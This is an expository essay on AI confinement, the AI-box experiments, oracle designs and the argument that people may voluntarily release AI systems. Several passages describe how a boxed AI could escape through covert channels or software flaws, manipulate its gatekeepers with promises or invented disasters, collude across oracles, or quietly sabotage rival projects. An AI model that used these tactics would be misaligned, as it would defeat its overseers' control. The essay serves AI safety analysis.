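# Voluntary delegation and the limits of AI confinement

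## What confinement is and what it was meant to achieve

Confinement, or boxing, means restricting an AI system's channels to the outside world so that it can affect the world only in ways its keepers permit. It is often the first remedy people suggest on hearing that an advanced AI system could be dangerous, because a system that can't act on the world can't harm it. The usual objection is that a clever enough system would escape. Another objection doesn't depend on the system being clever. Developers and users have their own reasons to connect AI systems to the internet, money and machinery, and if they choose to do so (voluntary delegation), the strength of the box hardly matters. How serious this objection is depends on what confinement was meant to achieve and how heavily anyone was relying on it.

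Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system on a single computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no robot arm or other device to operate. The permitted channels are a keyboard, on which a chemist types questions, and a screen, on which she reads the replies. The electricity the machine draws, the radio noise it gives off and the time it takes to reply are also channels, though nobody planned them. The chemist is a channel too, because she remembers the answers when she goes home. She is also the gatekeeper, the person who communicates with a confined system and has the power to let it out. Because the system acts only by answering questions, it is an oracle AI. It escapes if it gets out against its keepers' wishes, whether through a flaw in the equipment or by influencing the chemist.

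Confining an AI system in a box leaves its goals unchanged, whereas alignment means making its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Those people may be a single person, an institution or humanity as a whole, according to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. Confinement is attractive because it seems to work even on a system whose goals are wrong or unknown.

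Writers use "confinement" in different senses. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. The glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) limits "confinement" to measures within the AI system itself, such as code that stops it from moving objects or a metal box around its hardware, and uses "containment" for those measures together with measures in the rest of the world. Under the same glossary, confinement succeeds if the system does not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A system could therefore do a great deal of harm and still count as successfully confined.

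### From a leaky program to the oracle

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as sending the owner a message or writing to a file the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It could also exploit the locks that stop two programs from opening a file at once. The program would hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and an accomplice would read the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files would serve as clocks, one to announce each bit and one to acknowledge it. The program could even vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that an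 accomplice running at the same time could read the message from the slowdown. Lampson called paths like this last one, which were not meant to carry information, covert channels.

Total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program, would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical. Under his workable rules, the program may call software the customer trusts, and the customer must determine everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on leakage instead. Lampson saw no rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

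Two of his remarks matter for AI. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. He also distinguished leakage from the other way a program can harm its user, which is failing to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to that second problem short of certifying the program. His distinction, made decades before anyone needed it for AI, is roughly the one between confinement and alignment.

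Lampson was concerned with a dishonest person behind the program, but later writers on AI treated the program itself as the danger and sought to contain its influence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design still better machines, and Chalmers described one confined to a virtual world with no way to act on ours. Keepers could watch the systems inside and judge whether they were safe to release. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, quotes Chalmers's own objection that a useful system must have some effect on us, and that merely observing a virtual world lets information out of it. He called a box that leaked nothing "impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase that also appears in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

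Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and offered a protocol that "might delay" the harm while people continued to benefit from the system. He asked how to restrict an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains) to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorization. He proposed a series of security levels, from free conversation to no communication, with "safe questions" in the middle. A question is safe if a human could have found the answer unaided. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a researcher who asks which of two possible cures for cancer to pursue first. The researcher could have reached the better treatment anyway, so the answer only saves time. An oracle restricted to safe questions therefore cannot provide answers beyond human reach,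 which are the main reason for wanting a superintelligent one.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) made the fullest study of the oracle in *Thinking inside the box*. They reviewed methods of control one by one, including mixing in questions whose answers the keepers already know, leaving tempting resources in forbidden places as bait, comparing several different systems' answers to the same problem, and wiping the memory after each run. They also considered nesting virtual worlds, so that a system that broke out of one would land in the next, but did not think this very promising. They found it hard even to define an oracle, because "take no actions" is hard to state exactly. An oracle that wanted more computing power to answer better might slant its answers towards getting it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous.

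In a 2016 paper and the 2017 guidelines that followed it, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy returned to treating confinement as an engineering problem. They saw a container as a tool for testing an AGI, since developers are unlikely to get its goals right on the first try. The test has to be contained because a system that expects it may have reason to falsify the results, hide copies of itself or break into other machines. This purpose is narrower than confining a superintelligence permanently, and they wrote that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety".

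### Two ways out

Bloom and Multicore's wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* reduces the difficulty of confinement to whether the keepers can prevent the system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out.

The technical evidence was discouraging even for ordinary software. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the common products that isolate one program from another. Every major product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more would follow. They argued that disconnecting a machine from the internet helps less than it seems to, because it does not protect the tests, monitoring or hardware from a system that tries to tamper with them. They still expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk considerably, but found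 that "essentially no work has been done" on preventing tampering and hacking. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for software to isolate malicious AI systems, still described itself as the first paper to work out AI confinement in detail at the level of computer systems.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses a more abstract argument that aims to show no box can be perfect. It considers a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides for every program R and input D whether running R on D will harm people. If this procedure existed, it could also be used to decide whether any given program ever finishes. We could write a second program that runs the first to its end and then does something harmful, so that it does this harm only if the first program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether every program finishes, so Harm(R, D) cannot exist.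 The reasoning is valid, but as Yampolskiy observes in *On Controllability of AI*, it applies to arbitrary programs, so it rules out an infallible checker for all possible software. A keeper can still pull out a network cable without checking any program, and a cautious guard can refuse whatever it fails to verify, though this makes the system less useful. Whether a particular box will hold against a particular system is a practical question that the theorem does not answer.

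Manipulation is the harder kind of leak to prevent, because someone has to read the system's output. The tactics that Bloom and Multicore list are mostly offers and warnings. The system promises wealth to whoever frees it, says that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or predicts a disaster and, once it happens, says that it could have prevented it. Keepers could withhold all knowledge of human beings from the system, which would make such appeals less likely but, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, would also greatly limit the work it could do. They could also restrict the system to messages too short to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues thought this side of the problem was the more encouraging one, and credited Yampolskiy's limits on communication.

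### The AI-box games

Most people who have heard of boxing know it through a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2002. He kept meeting people who said they could always just say no to a machine, so he offered to play the machine himself. He and a gatekeeper would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

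After the second game he wrote down a protocol. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal or dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The release must be knowing and voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the decision and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players skip ahead a week. Neither player reveals what they said.

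Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who stood to lose far more money. He won one, lost two, and then stopped. Bloom and Multicore count 26 further games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Corwin also got out in many of his games, but not all. Hobbyists have kept playing, and both sides have won games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the whole thing uninteresting.

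These results don't give a success rate, because the players were self-selected, the numbers are tiny, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine giving in, a group unlike any real staff of operators. He wrote afterwards that money had tempted him to break this policy in the three later games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. The rules also prevent gatekeepers from sleeping on the decision or getting a second opinion, which a sensible operator would do first. His poorer record at higher stakes is consistent with the suspicion that people with $10 at stake didn't try very hard to refuse, though three games can't establish this.

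The secrecy is the most serious weakness of these experiments as evidence, because nobody can examine the winning argument. Yudkowsky wanted it kept secret so that sceptics could not read it and say that they would never have fallen for it. Some readers guessed that he had told his gatekeepers that a win would make the public take AI risk seriously, which would be a reason from outside the game to let him out. He denied using any such trick, but nobody can check this while the logs are sealed.

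The results still count against the claim that a person who has resolved to refuse cannot be persuaded through a text terminal. One honest counterexample is enough to refute a claim that absolute, especially when the persuader is only human. Yudkowsky claimed no more than this and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### How much rested on the box

The box was central to popular argument about AI safety. Yudkowsky introduces his game with a dialogue that opens more or less with the line "Why not just keep it in sealed hardware?", and Bloom and Multicore write that people often propose that a boxed AI would be harmless. The games were a memorable response to that belief, so outsiders following the debate could easily conclude that AI safety depended on the gatekeeper's willpower.

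Researchers saw a limited role for confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the field's proposals into measures by society, external constraints on an AGI, and the design of the AGI's own motives, and they list confinement as one of the external constraints. They report that "the consensus seems to be" that such constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They still consider confinement and oracle AI among the more promising medium-term options, but for long-term safety they look to systems that learn human values or have a human-like architecture.

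Their case for boxes as a "first line of defense" is practical. A team that builds the first AGI unexpectedly may have spent little on security, but that AGI might be limited enough for a box to hold. Cheap software that anyone could install would make such a team more likely to take precautions. They also saw a risk that a team would run a basic confinement routine and think it had done enough, and they ended up "somewhat cautious" about recommending the work.

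Other writers came to much the same view. Babcock and colleagues cite the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey, describes confinement as intuitive but not ideal as a long-term solution. In *Ep 233* of the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy argues that boxing only gains time. The agreement is narrower than it looks, because nobody polled the field and Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote several of the texts that report or express it. Still, it is hard to find a researcher in this literature who proposed relying on a box alone to make a superintelligence safe.

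Nearly everyone in the escape debate, including those sceptical of boxes, assumed that the keepers want the box to stay shut, at least until they are satisfied that the system is safe. Lampson's customer confines the program to protect his own data. Babcock and colleagues base their threat model on an AGI's possible goals and abilities. Their developers want the container to hold, although an awkward one may tempt them to break something to get their work done. Sotala and Yampolskiy are a partial exception, since they briefly discuss the temptations that owners of an oracle would face. Yudkowsky's protocol shows the assumption most clearly. The gatekeeper starts out determined to refuse and loses only by deciding to let the AI go. Granting the AI a limited internet connection does not count as losing, even though a real system could obviously use one to escape.

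## What counts as voluntary delegation

Voluntary delegation means people choosing to give an AI system access, resources or authority that confinement would deny it. Suppose the chemist in the locked room grows tired of typing in journal articles and plugs in a network cable so that the system can look them up. The system did nothing to get this connection. If it had gained the same connection by exploiting a flaw in the software around it, that would be escape.

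To tell whether delegation is voluntary, it helps to ask who grants the access, whether they know what they are granting, and whether they can take it back. Delegation requires a person with authority over the system to grant the access, whereas in an escape the system takes it or manipulates somebody into granting it. The person delegating must also know what access they are giving, though they need not foresee what the system will do with it. A stricter requirement would rule out all delegation, because nobody can list everything a capable system could do with a network connection. An administrator who means to share one folder but mistakenly shares all of a company's files has delegated only the folder. If the system then uses the other files against the company's wishes, it has exploited a technical weakness.

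Whether access can be revoked does not distinguish delegation from escape, since a deliberate grant can be permanent and engineers may recapture an escaped program within the hour. Being able to revoke access still matters because it affects how much harm a mistake can do. A chemist who connects an AI system to a network can unplug the cable as soon as she notices trouble, but she can't recall anything the system has already sent.

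### From reading a web page to full release

The smallest permission people commonly give an AI system is to read from the internet. The system can then learn things that careful keepers might have withheld, including facts about the laboratory, its staff and human psychology. It can also send out small amounts of information, because a computer has to send a request to fetch a page, and whoever runs the website can see which page it requested and when. A system could spell out a message in the addresses it requests, much as Lampson's program could signal by opening and closing files.

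Permission to write to the internet, by sending email or filling in forms, widens that channel. Until now the system could influence only the chemist. With an email account, it can approach strangers who never agreed to guard anything and may not know they are dealing with a machine. Copies of its messages stay on their computers after the chemist disconnects the system.

A system that is allowed to run code can have effects without anyone reading its output. It can write a program that tries thousands of variations of a task overnight, or one that looks for flaws in the surrounding software. Developers sometimes limit what such code can access, but these limits often fail, according to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in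 11 software frameworks built around language models. Nineteen of them let an attacker run code remotely.

With money, the system can buy what it can't make or do for itself, such as computing power, labour and physical goods. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. A superhuman system emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory for building more advanced machinery. The example is speculative, but it shows that a system with email and a bank account may not need a robotic body to act in the physical world.

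An AI that controls an actuator, any device through which software moves or changes physical things, can act without a person carrying out each step. A chemist doing an experiment by hand may notice that something is wrong and stop, but that check is lost when a robot arm does the steps for her. Disconnecting the AI from the arm prevents further movements but doesn't undo those already made.

A system with authority to make an organisation's decisions could direct its employees without persuading them one at a time, because they carry out a manager's instructions as part of the job. It could also widen its own access by deciding that its work needs more computers or a larger budget. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines creators who put their system in control of a major corporation and leave it free to use the corporation's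 resources as it likes.

In full release, or voluntary release, the keepers let the system act freely, and nobody is responsible any longer for overruling it or taking its tools away. The system may gain no new tools, since one that runs a corporation already has most of them. Sotala lists reasons people might go this far, from profit to desperation.

This order is only rough. An account with $20 in it is a smaller grant than permission to change a power station's software. Grants also combine, as the protein example shows, so a keeper who considers each request separately can underestimate their combined effect.

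### Hard cases

A gatekeeper whom the AI persuades to open the box is the hardest case to classify. He acts deliberately, and Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game even required the release to be knowing and voluntary. Yet Sotala lists social manipulation under escape, next to technical weakness. This seems right, because the AI has still defeated its keepers' wish to confine it, by manipulating a person instead of exploiting a technical flaw.

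A system can ask for something without manipulating anyone. If a programmer's AI system truthfully reports that it can't finish a job without access to a database, and she grants the access, she has delegated. A workable test is whether the person granting access would still have agreed after learning everything about how and why the system asked. The programmer would have, but a gatekeeper who gave in to an invented prediction of disaster would not. It also matters whose decision it was, since an employee who opens the box against his employer's rules has not delegated anything on the employer's behalf. Nobody can apply this test to Yudkowsky's own AI-box victories because the transcripts are secret. He may have deceived his gatekeepers or given them a reason they would still accept.

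Approving one purchase is a much smaller delegation. Suppose an AI system finds a train ticket and asks whether to buy it, and the user reads the price and the date and clicks yes. This is delegation, because a confined system could not have filled in the payment form, but she knows exactly what she is permitting, and the permission ends with the sale. With a standing permission to spend $500 a month, she may see the purchases only afterwards. If she has approved two hundred single requests and no longer reads them, the system has a standing permission in practice.

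A developer who publishes open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run, does so knowingly and cannot take them back. But the files do nothing until somebody runs them. One person may run the model on a laptop with no network connection, and another may give it a bank account. Publishing the weights therefore does not by itself give an AI system access to anything. The developer permanently passes the role of keeper to everyone who downloads the files, and each of them decides what to delegate.

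A company that runs a model on its own computers and gives it wide access to source code, email and experiments has delegated a great deal to it, even if the model never leaves the building. The model is confined only if the boundary is drawn around the whole company, and that boundary also contains the company's most valuable property. It makes more sense to draw the boundary around the model's own machine. The model could do serious harm without sending any data outside the company, for instance by inserting a flaw into software that customers will later install. The company can switch the model off as long as the model can't tamper with the switch or with the records that would reveal the trouble. Wide access also makes escape easier. A model that copies itself to an outside server against the company's wishes has escaped, even if it used passwords that the company gave it.

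### Confined but effectively in control

An AI system can also gain authority without its keepers widening any of its channels. Sotala's blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes three ways boxing can fail. The system may escape, its keepers may release it, or it may stay contained and end up in control anyway. In his 2018 summary, he calls the last outcome "confined but effectively in control". His example is a system that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

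A company could gradually stop checking an AI system's advice. At first, a manager compares the advice with her own judgement. Where they differ, the system usually turns out to be right, so the comparison begins to seem like a waste of time. She stops making it, and the people she trains never learn how. Sotala writes that people who ought to verify advice may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to do so.

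Most of his illustrations involve much simpler machines, and they also appear in his survey with Yampolskiy. One is APACHE, an expert system that gives medical advice to doctors. Following a discussion by Friedman, Sotala and Yampolskiy write that as doctors come to trust APACHE, they may act on its recommendations automatically and find them difficult to challenge, until it in effect dictates clinical decisions. Another illustration involves bureaucrats, who often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for a bad outcome. Following an AI system's recommendation would protect them even better. The survey also describes robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust the robot enough to fire wherever it points, their control over the trigger is close to a formality. Human control is similarly limited in some missile defence systems,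 whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

These examples are weak evidence about how people would treat a future AI adviser. The passage on APACHE is a warning about what may happen and gives no count of how often doctors deferred. The missile operators defer because they have no time, an excuse that a board of directors with a month to decide would not have. The examples do show that people can give up their judgement to a machine that isn't clever and isn't trying to make them do so.

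A company that habitually follows an AI system's recommendations can give the system real authority through a long series of small decisions. Each person who follows a recommendation does so freely and knowingly, but nobody ever decides to put the system in charge. The company could in principle return to human judgement at any time, though it may eventually have no one left who can run the business that way. This still counts as voluntary delegation, but "voluntary" describes the individual decisions better than the result.

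How often people follow a system's advice is a poor measure of who is in control. An engineer may accept every answer her calculator gives and remain entirely in charge, because she would notice an absurd one. Likewise, a board may remain in charge if it examines each proposal and finds all of them good. Its control is in doubt when it would do the same thing whether the advice was good or bad. A perfect record shows only that the advice has been good so far, and a system with aims of its own might give excellent advice until those aims diverged from the company's.

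Experts would disagree about when such a company had lost control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions from AI and from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. According to their organisation, Apollo Research, some define loss of control as losing reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The board loses control in the first sense when it stops examining the advice, and in the second only when it could no longer manage without the system, perhaps years later.

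Sotala also has a scenario called "Is humanity feeling lucky?", in which Google lets an adviser AI guide its product launches and strategy. The company grows more powerful, takes increasingly questionable actions, and becomes too strong for society to stop. The adviser also writes code that people find hard to understand, which detects and quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant power in the world. Sotala classifies this AI as confined, but the label fits poorly because a company that runs programs it can't follow on machines connected to the world has delegated far more to the AI than giving advice.

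A confined system can do harm without having any authority. A commenter on the discussion page for *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* imagines a computer system that helps a terrorist design a virus. The system has no values and never leaves the machine it runs on. It is also not an agent, meaning a system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps. The terrorist is in control throughout, and confinement protects nobody because the danger comes from what he does with the answer.

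### Alice

The board of directors could at least check its adviser's work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot check the work of a sufficiently advanced system, so confining the system is either useless or unsafe.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* argues that it is easy to stop an AI system from affecting the world: you could bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But people build such systems to cure cancer or invent new technology, and a buried computer does neither. Suppose instead that the system may talk to one person, Alice, and that its keepers hope to obtain miraculous inventions through her. To help build things that no human could have built alone, Alice will almost certainly have to perform many actions that she doesn't fully understand. The system can then act in the world through her.

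Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people mistake this argument for the claim that a clever enough AI could persuade any gatekeeper to let it out. They think it probably could, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Even if Alice can't be bribed or frightened and never opens the box, any machine she builds from the system's design will do whatever the design makes it do.

Yudkowsky thinks inspecting the design first would not save Alice. *AGI Ruin* compares her to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct plans for an air conditioner. He could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the device relies on physical laws he has never heard of. An AI's outputs also take effect through the whole of the real world, which nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky argues that if Alice could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that produced it must be much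 weaker than humans in that field.

The argument is convincing about inventions of this kind, but weaker as a claim about every useful answer, because people can sometimes check things they don't understand. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 may take many tries, but if a stranger offers 89 and 97, a single multiplication is enough to check them, whether or not the stranger is honest.

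Yudkowsky replies that answers of this sort are too weak to matter. He wants a pivotal act, his term for something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he holds that humans could not check any AGI output that was pivotal. Being pivotal is a much higher standard than being useful, and a cure for one disease would not meet it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people can safely get from a confined AI and partly about whether that would be enough.

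### Answers that need no trust

Yampolskiy's "safe questions" are ones a human could have answered unaided. Asking only these limits the damage from a bad answer, even if nobody checks it. In one example, the system is asked which of two cancer treatments to try first. If it deliberately picks the wrong one, the cure arrives later, as might have happened anyway. Alice would not be acting on the system's behalf, since humans devised both treatments and will test both.

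The protection weakens as the keepers ask more questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers select one of more than a million possible courses of action. Even if a human could have made each choice, the system could steer the whole series to an outcome that no human would have reached. Good answers would also tempt the keepers to ask for longer ones.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to get an AI system to answer questions that humans can't. They assumed that the system was arbitrarily intelligent and eager to escape, and that at least one message would let it do so. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for sending such a message.

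The keepers ask for a prediction of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. Most of the time the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the machinery hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the prediction. The reward is

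R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². On average that score is highest when o equals the expected value of F, so honesty pays. Manipulation doesn't, because whenever there is a reader to manipulate, the reward is already zero. The oracle's best policy is to report what it expects F to be if nobody ever sees the prediction.

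A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which is not always what its keepers want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. When people saw it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, because investors and customers reacted. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions, could have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would have made it true. The counterfactual design gives up some accuracy to remove that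 kind of influence.

This method works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If the keepers ask whether a treatment works, someone has to run the trial whenever the answer stays hidden. The method also depends on the oracle pursuing the reward. *AGI Ruin* disputes this, arguing that training a system on a precise measure does not produce one that cares about the measure. An oracle that wanted freedom for its own sake would still have reason to put its escape message in the answers that people read. The mathematics is sound, but the keepers still have to trust that the oracle wants the reward.

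Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that the keepers believe to be harmless. Combining answers is again dangerous. Suppose the keepers are confident that no five-bit message can hurt them, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can't check one half before receiving the other, the oracles could collude by each supplying half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break into small parts whose answers somebody can verify one at a time.

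Formal mathematics comes closest to removing the need for trust. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano imagines a brilliant genie that hates you, kept in a bottle with a filter that can alter its messages in any way you like before you hear them. A proof checker is a real filter of this kind. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes restricting a boxed oracle to provably correct answers to formally specified questions. The question then determines the answer, so the oracle can only give it or stay silent. A cautious keeper would see only the checker's verdict, not the proof, because a theorem may have many valid proofs and the choice among them could carry a message.

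Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommended work in this area as a contribution to AI safety. They observed that a theorem prover can verify every step because the user must build strictly from formal axioms, which often made these proofs harder to write than even the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. AI has since removed much of that difficulty. In October 2026 Axiom Math, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which completed the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

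That theorem was already known, but in November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof and that human experts had since gone through it and understood it. People could therefore accept a useful result that no human had found without trusting the machine that found it. This is a counterexample to the dilemma if the dilemma is meant to cover every useful output.

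The check has limits even in mathematics. Someone must make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, which is harder when a theorem needs many pages of definitions. The checker could also contain a flaw. Even a correct answer can be harmful. For example, a fast method for factoring very large numbers would pass every test and break much of the encryption that protects the internet.

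Programs can also come with proofs, if their users can state precisely what the programs should do. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a limit related to the one in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, but neither result prevents a keeper from accepting only the programs whose proofs pass.

*Containment Verification* (2026) applies formal proof to the software layer between an AI system and the outside world. The method assumes that the AI may attempt any action the interface can express, and proves that the layer will behave correctly in every case. Testing or training the AI can't support so strong a guarantee, because the results depend on how the model behaves. A developer might use such a method to prove that no payment above $50 will ever go through. The proof would hold even against a superintelligence, as long as the machine runs the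 software as written. It would not show whether a $40 payment was wise, or prove anything about the AI itself.

Most of what people want from an advanced system has no specification that a computer could check. No one has formally defined what it means for a medicine or a law to do no harm. A clinical trial can at least show whether a drug works, no matter who or what designed it, but it takes years and may miss harms that appear later or that nobody thought to measure. A company choosing its strategy can't run the same year twice to compare the results, so its directors have to rely on their own judgement or on the system's.

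## The argument, premise by premise

The escape debate is about how well a box can hold. Suppose that someone has built a perfect one, which no AI system can break out of or talk its way out of. The argument from voluntary delegation is that even this would not be enough:

1. Confinement protects only against systems that are confined.
2. Some actors able to run a dangerous system will have reason to connect it to the world or release it.
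3. One actor confining its system does not stop another from releasing theirs.
4. One such release may be enough for catastrophe.

Therefore a perfect box, even if it existed, would not make the world safe.

The chemist, for example, puts her system in the perfect box, and it stays there for as long as she likes. A laboratory across town trains a similar system and gives it an email account and a budget. Her box works as intended but has no effect on what the other system does.

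The logic has a small gap. Premise 2 gives people a reason to release a system, but people often don't act on the reasons they have. For the conclusion to follow, at least one of them has to act, which becomes more likely as more actors have the means and as time passes. The premises don't establish how likely a release is, or whether one would be enough. The conclusion is also modest, because it allows that the world might be safe for some other reason, such as every developer having solved alignment.

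### How the argument took shape

Vernor Vinge anticipated several parts of the argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay first presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted the imminent creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and his objection to confining them was that they could escape. In a passage quoted in *satchlj's Shortform*, he disagrees with Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine such machines and safely use their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free.

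Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. According to *Deep Dive*, a later commentary, he thought the competitive advantage of automation was so compelling that forbidding it would only let someone else get it first. This argument is close to premises 2 and 3, but it is about building machines rather than releasing them. He didn't need to apply it to boxes because he expected them to fail anyway.

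In an online discussion of AI confinement, one commenter remarked that thousands of people connected machine-learning projects to the internet without thinking about the supposed risk. He meant this as reassurance. He wrote that the usual problem was that the world ignored these programs, and that smarter programs would come with smarter boxes. He compared the keepers to jailers with the whole force of society behind them. This comparison assumes that the keepers want to keep the programs confined.

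Sotala and Yampolskiy questioned that assumption in their survey, published in a journal in 2015 after an earlier version in 2013, according to Sotala's list of his *Academic Papers*. They observed that external constraints make an AGI less useful, because one that acts freely could serve its creators better, and so they thought it less likely that everyone would adopt such constraints. Under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released", they applied the same reasoning to systems that only answer questions. Trading software makes decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, and its owners gain by making it both faster and better informed. They predicted a similar shift away from human approval wherever opponents compete for high stakes and have to act quickly, such as in corporate management, fraud detection and warfare. Because an oracle is fairly easy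 to turn into a free-acting system, and many people would have an incentive to do it, they concluded that oracles were a useful stepping stone but not a solution by themselves.

Sotala put the point more simply in an online discussion of MIRI's technical research agenda. Someone had proposed keeping an AGI as a tool, with little ability to model people and no internet access. Sotala agreed that this should contain the AGI in most cases, but said it would work only if everyone did it, and he expected the incentives not to would be immense. He concluded that researchers needed an approach that also worked for more autonomous systems.

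Sotala's 2016 post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* is the clearest statement of the argument. A cautious group may build an AI and contain it successfully, he writes, but this may be of limited benefit if another group later deliberately releases one. He concludes that developing ways to confine AIs is not sufficient, "even if we knew that those ways worked". The post belongs to a series answering critics who thought the case for AI risk depended on a long chain of events all happening. Sotala replied that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that disaster could come by any of several routes, including voluntary release, so blocking one route would not prevent it.

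Sotala developed the post into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). The chapter separates two challenges that confinement has to meet. The technical challenge is to keep the AI confined while still getting useful information out of it. The social challenge is that the people in charge may have reasons to relax or abandon the safeguards, even when the box works.

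### Five reasons to open the box

The chapter gives five kinds of reason for releasing an AI system. Each needs only a short example:

- Profit or competition: a trading firm lets its software buy and sell without approval, because a rival's software would otherwise get there first.
- Crime or terrorism: a criminal sets up a company for an AI to run, expecting that prosecutors will struggle to convict him of crimes the AI chose to commit.
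- Ethical conviction: a designer comes to see her AI as something like a child and believes it deserves to act for itself.
- Confidence: a research team connects its system to the internet because the team thinks the system is too weak to be dangerous, or that it shares human values.
- Desperation: a dying man frees a system that offers him a small chance of survival.

The dying man may know exactly how dangerous the system is. Sotala takes this case from Miller, who pointed out that releasing it would be rational for someone who mainly values his own survival. If his doctors give him a 1% chance of living and the system would raise it to 5%, he will release it even if it is quite likely to kill thousands of strangers.

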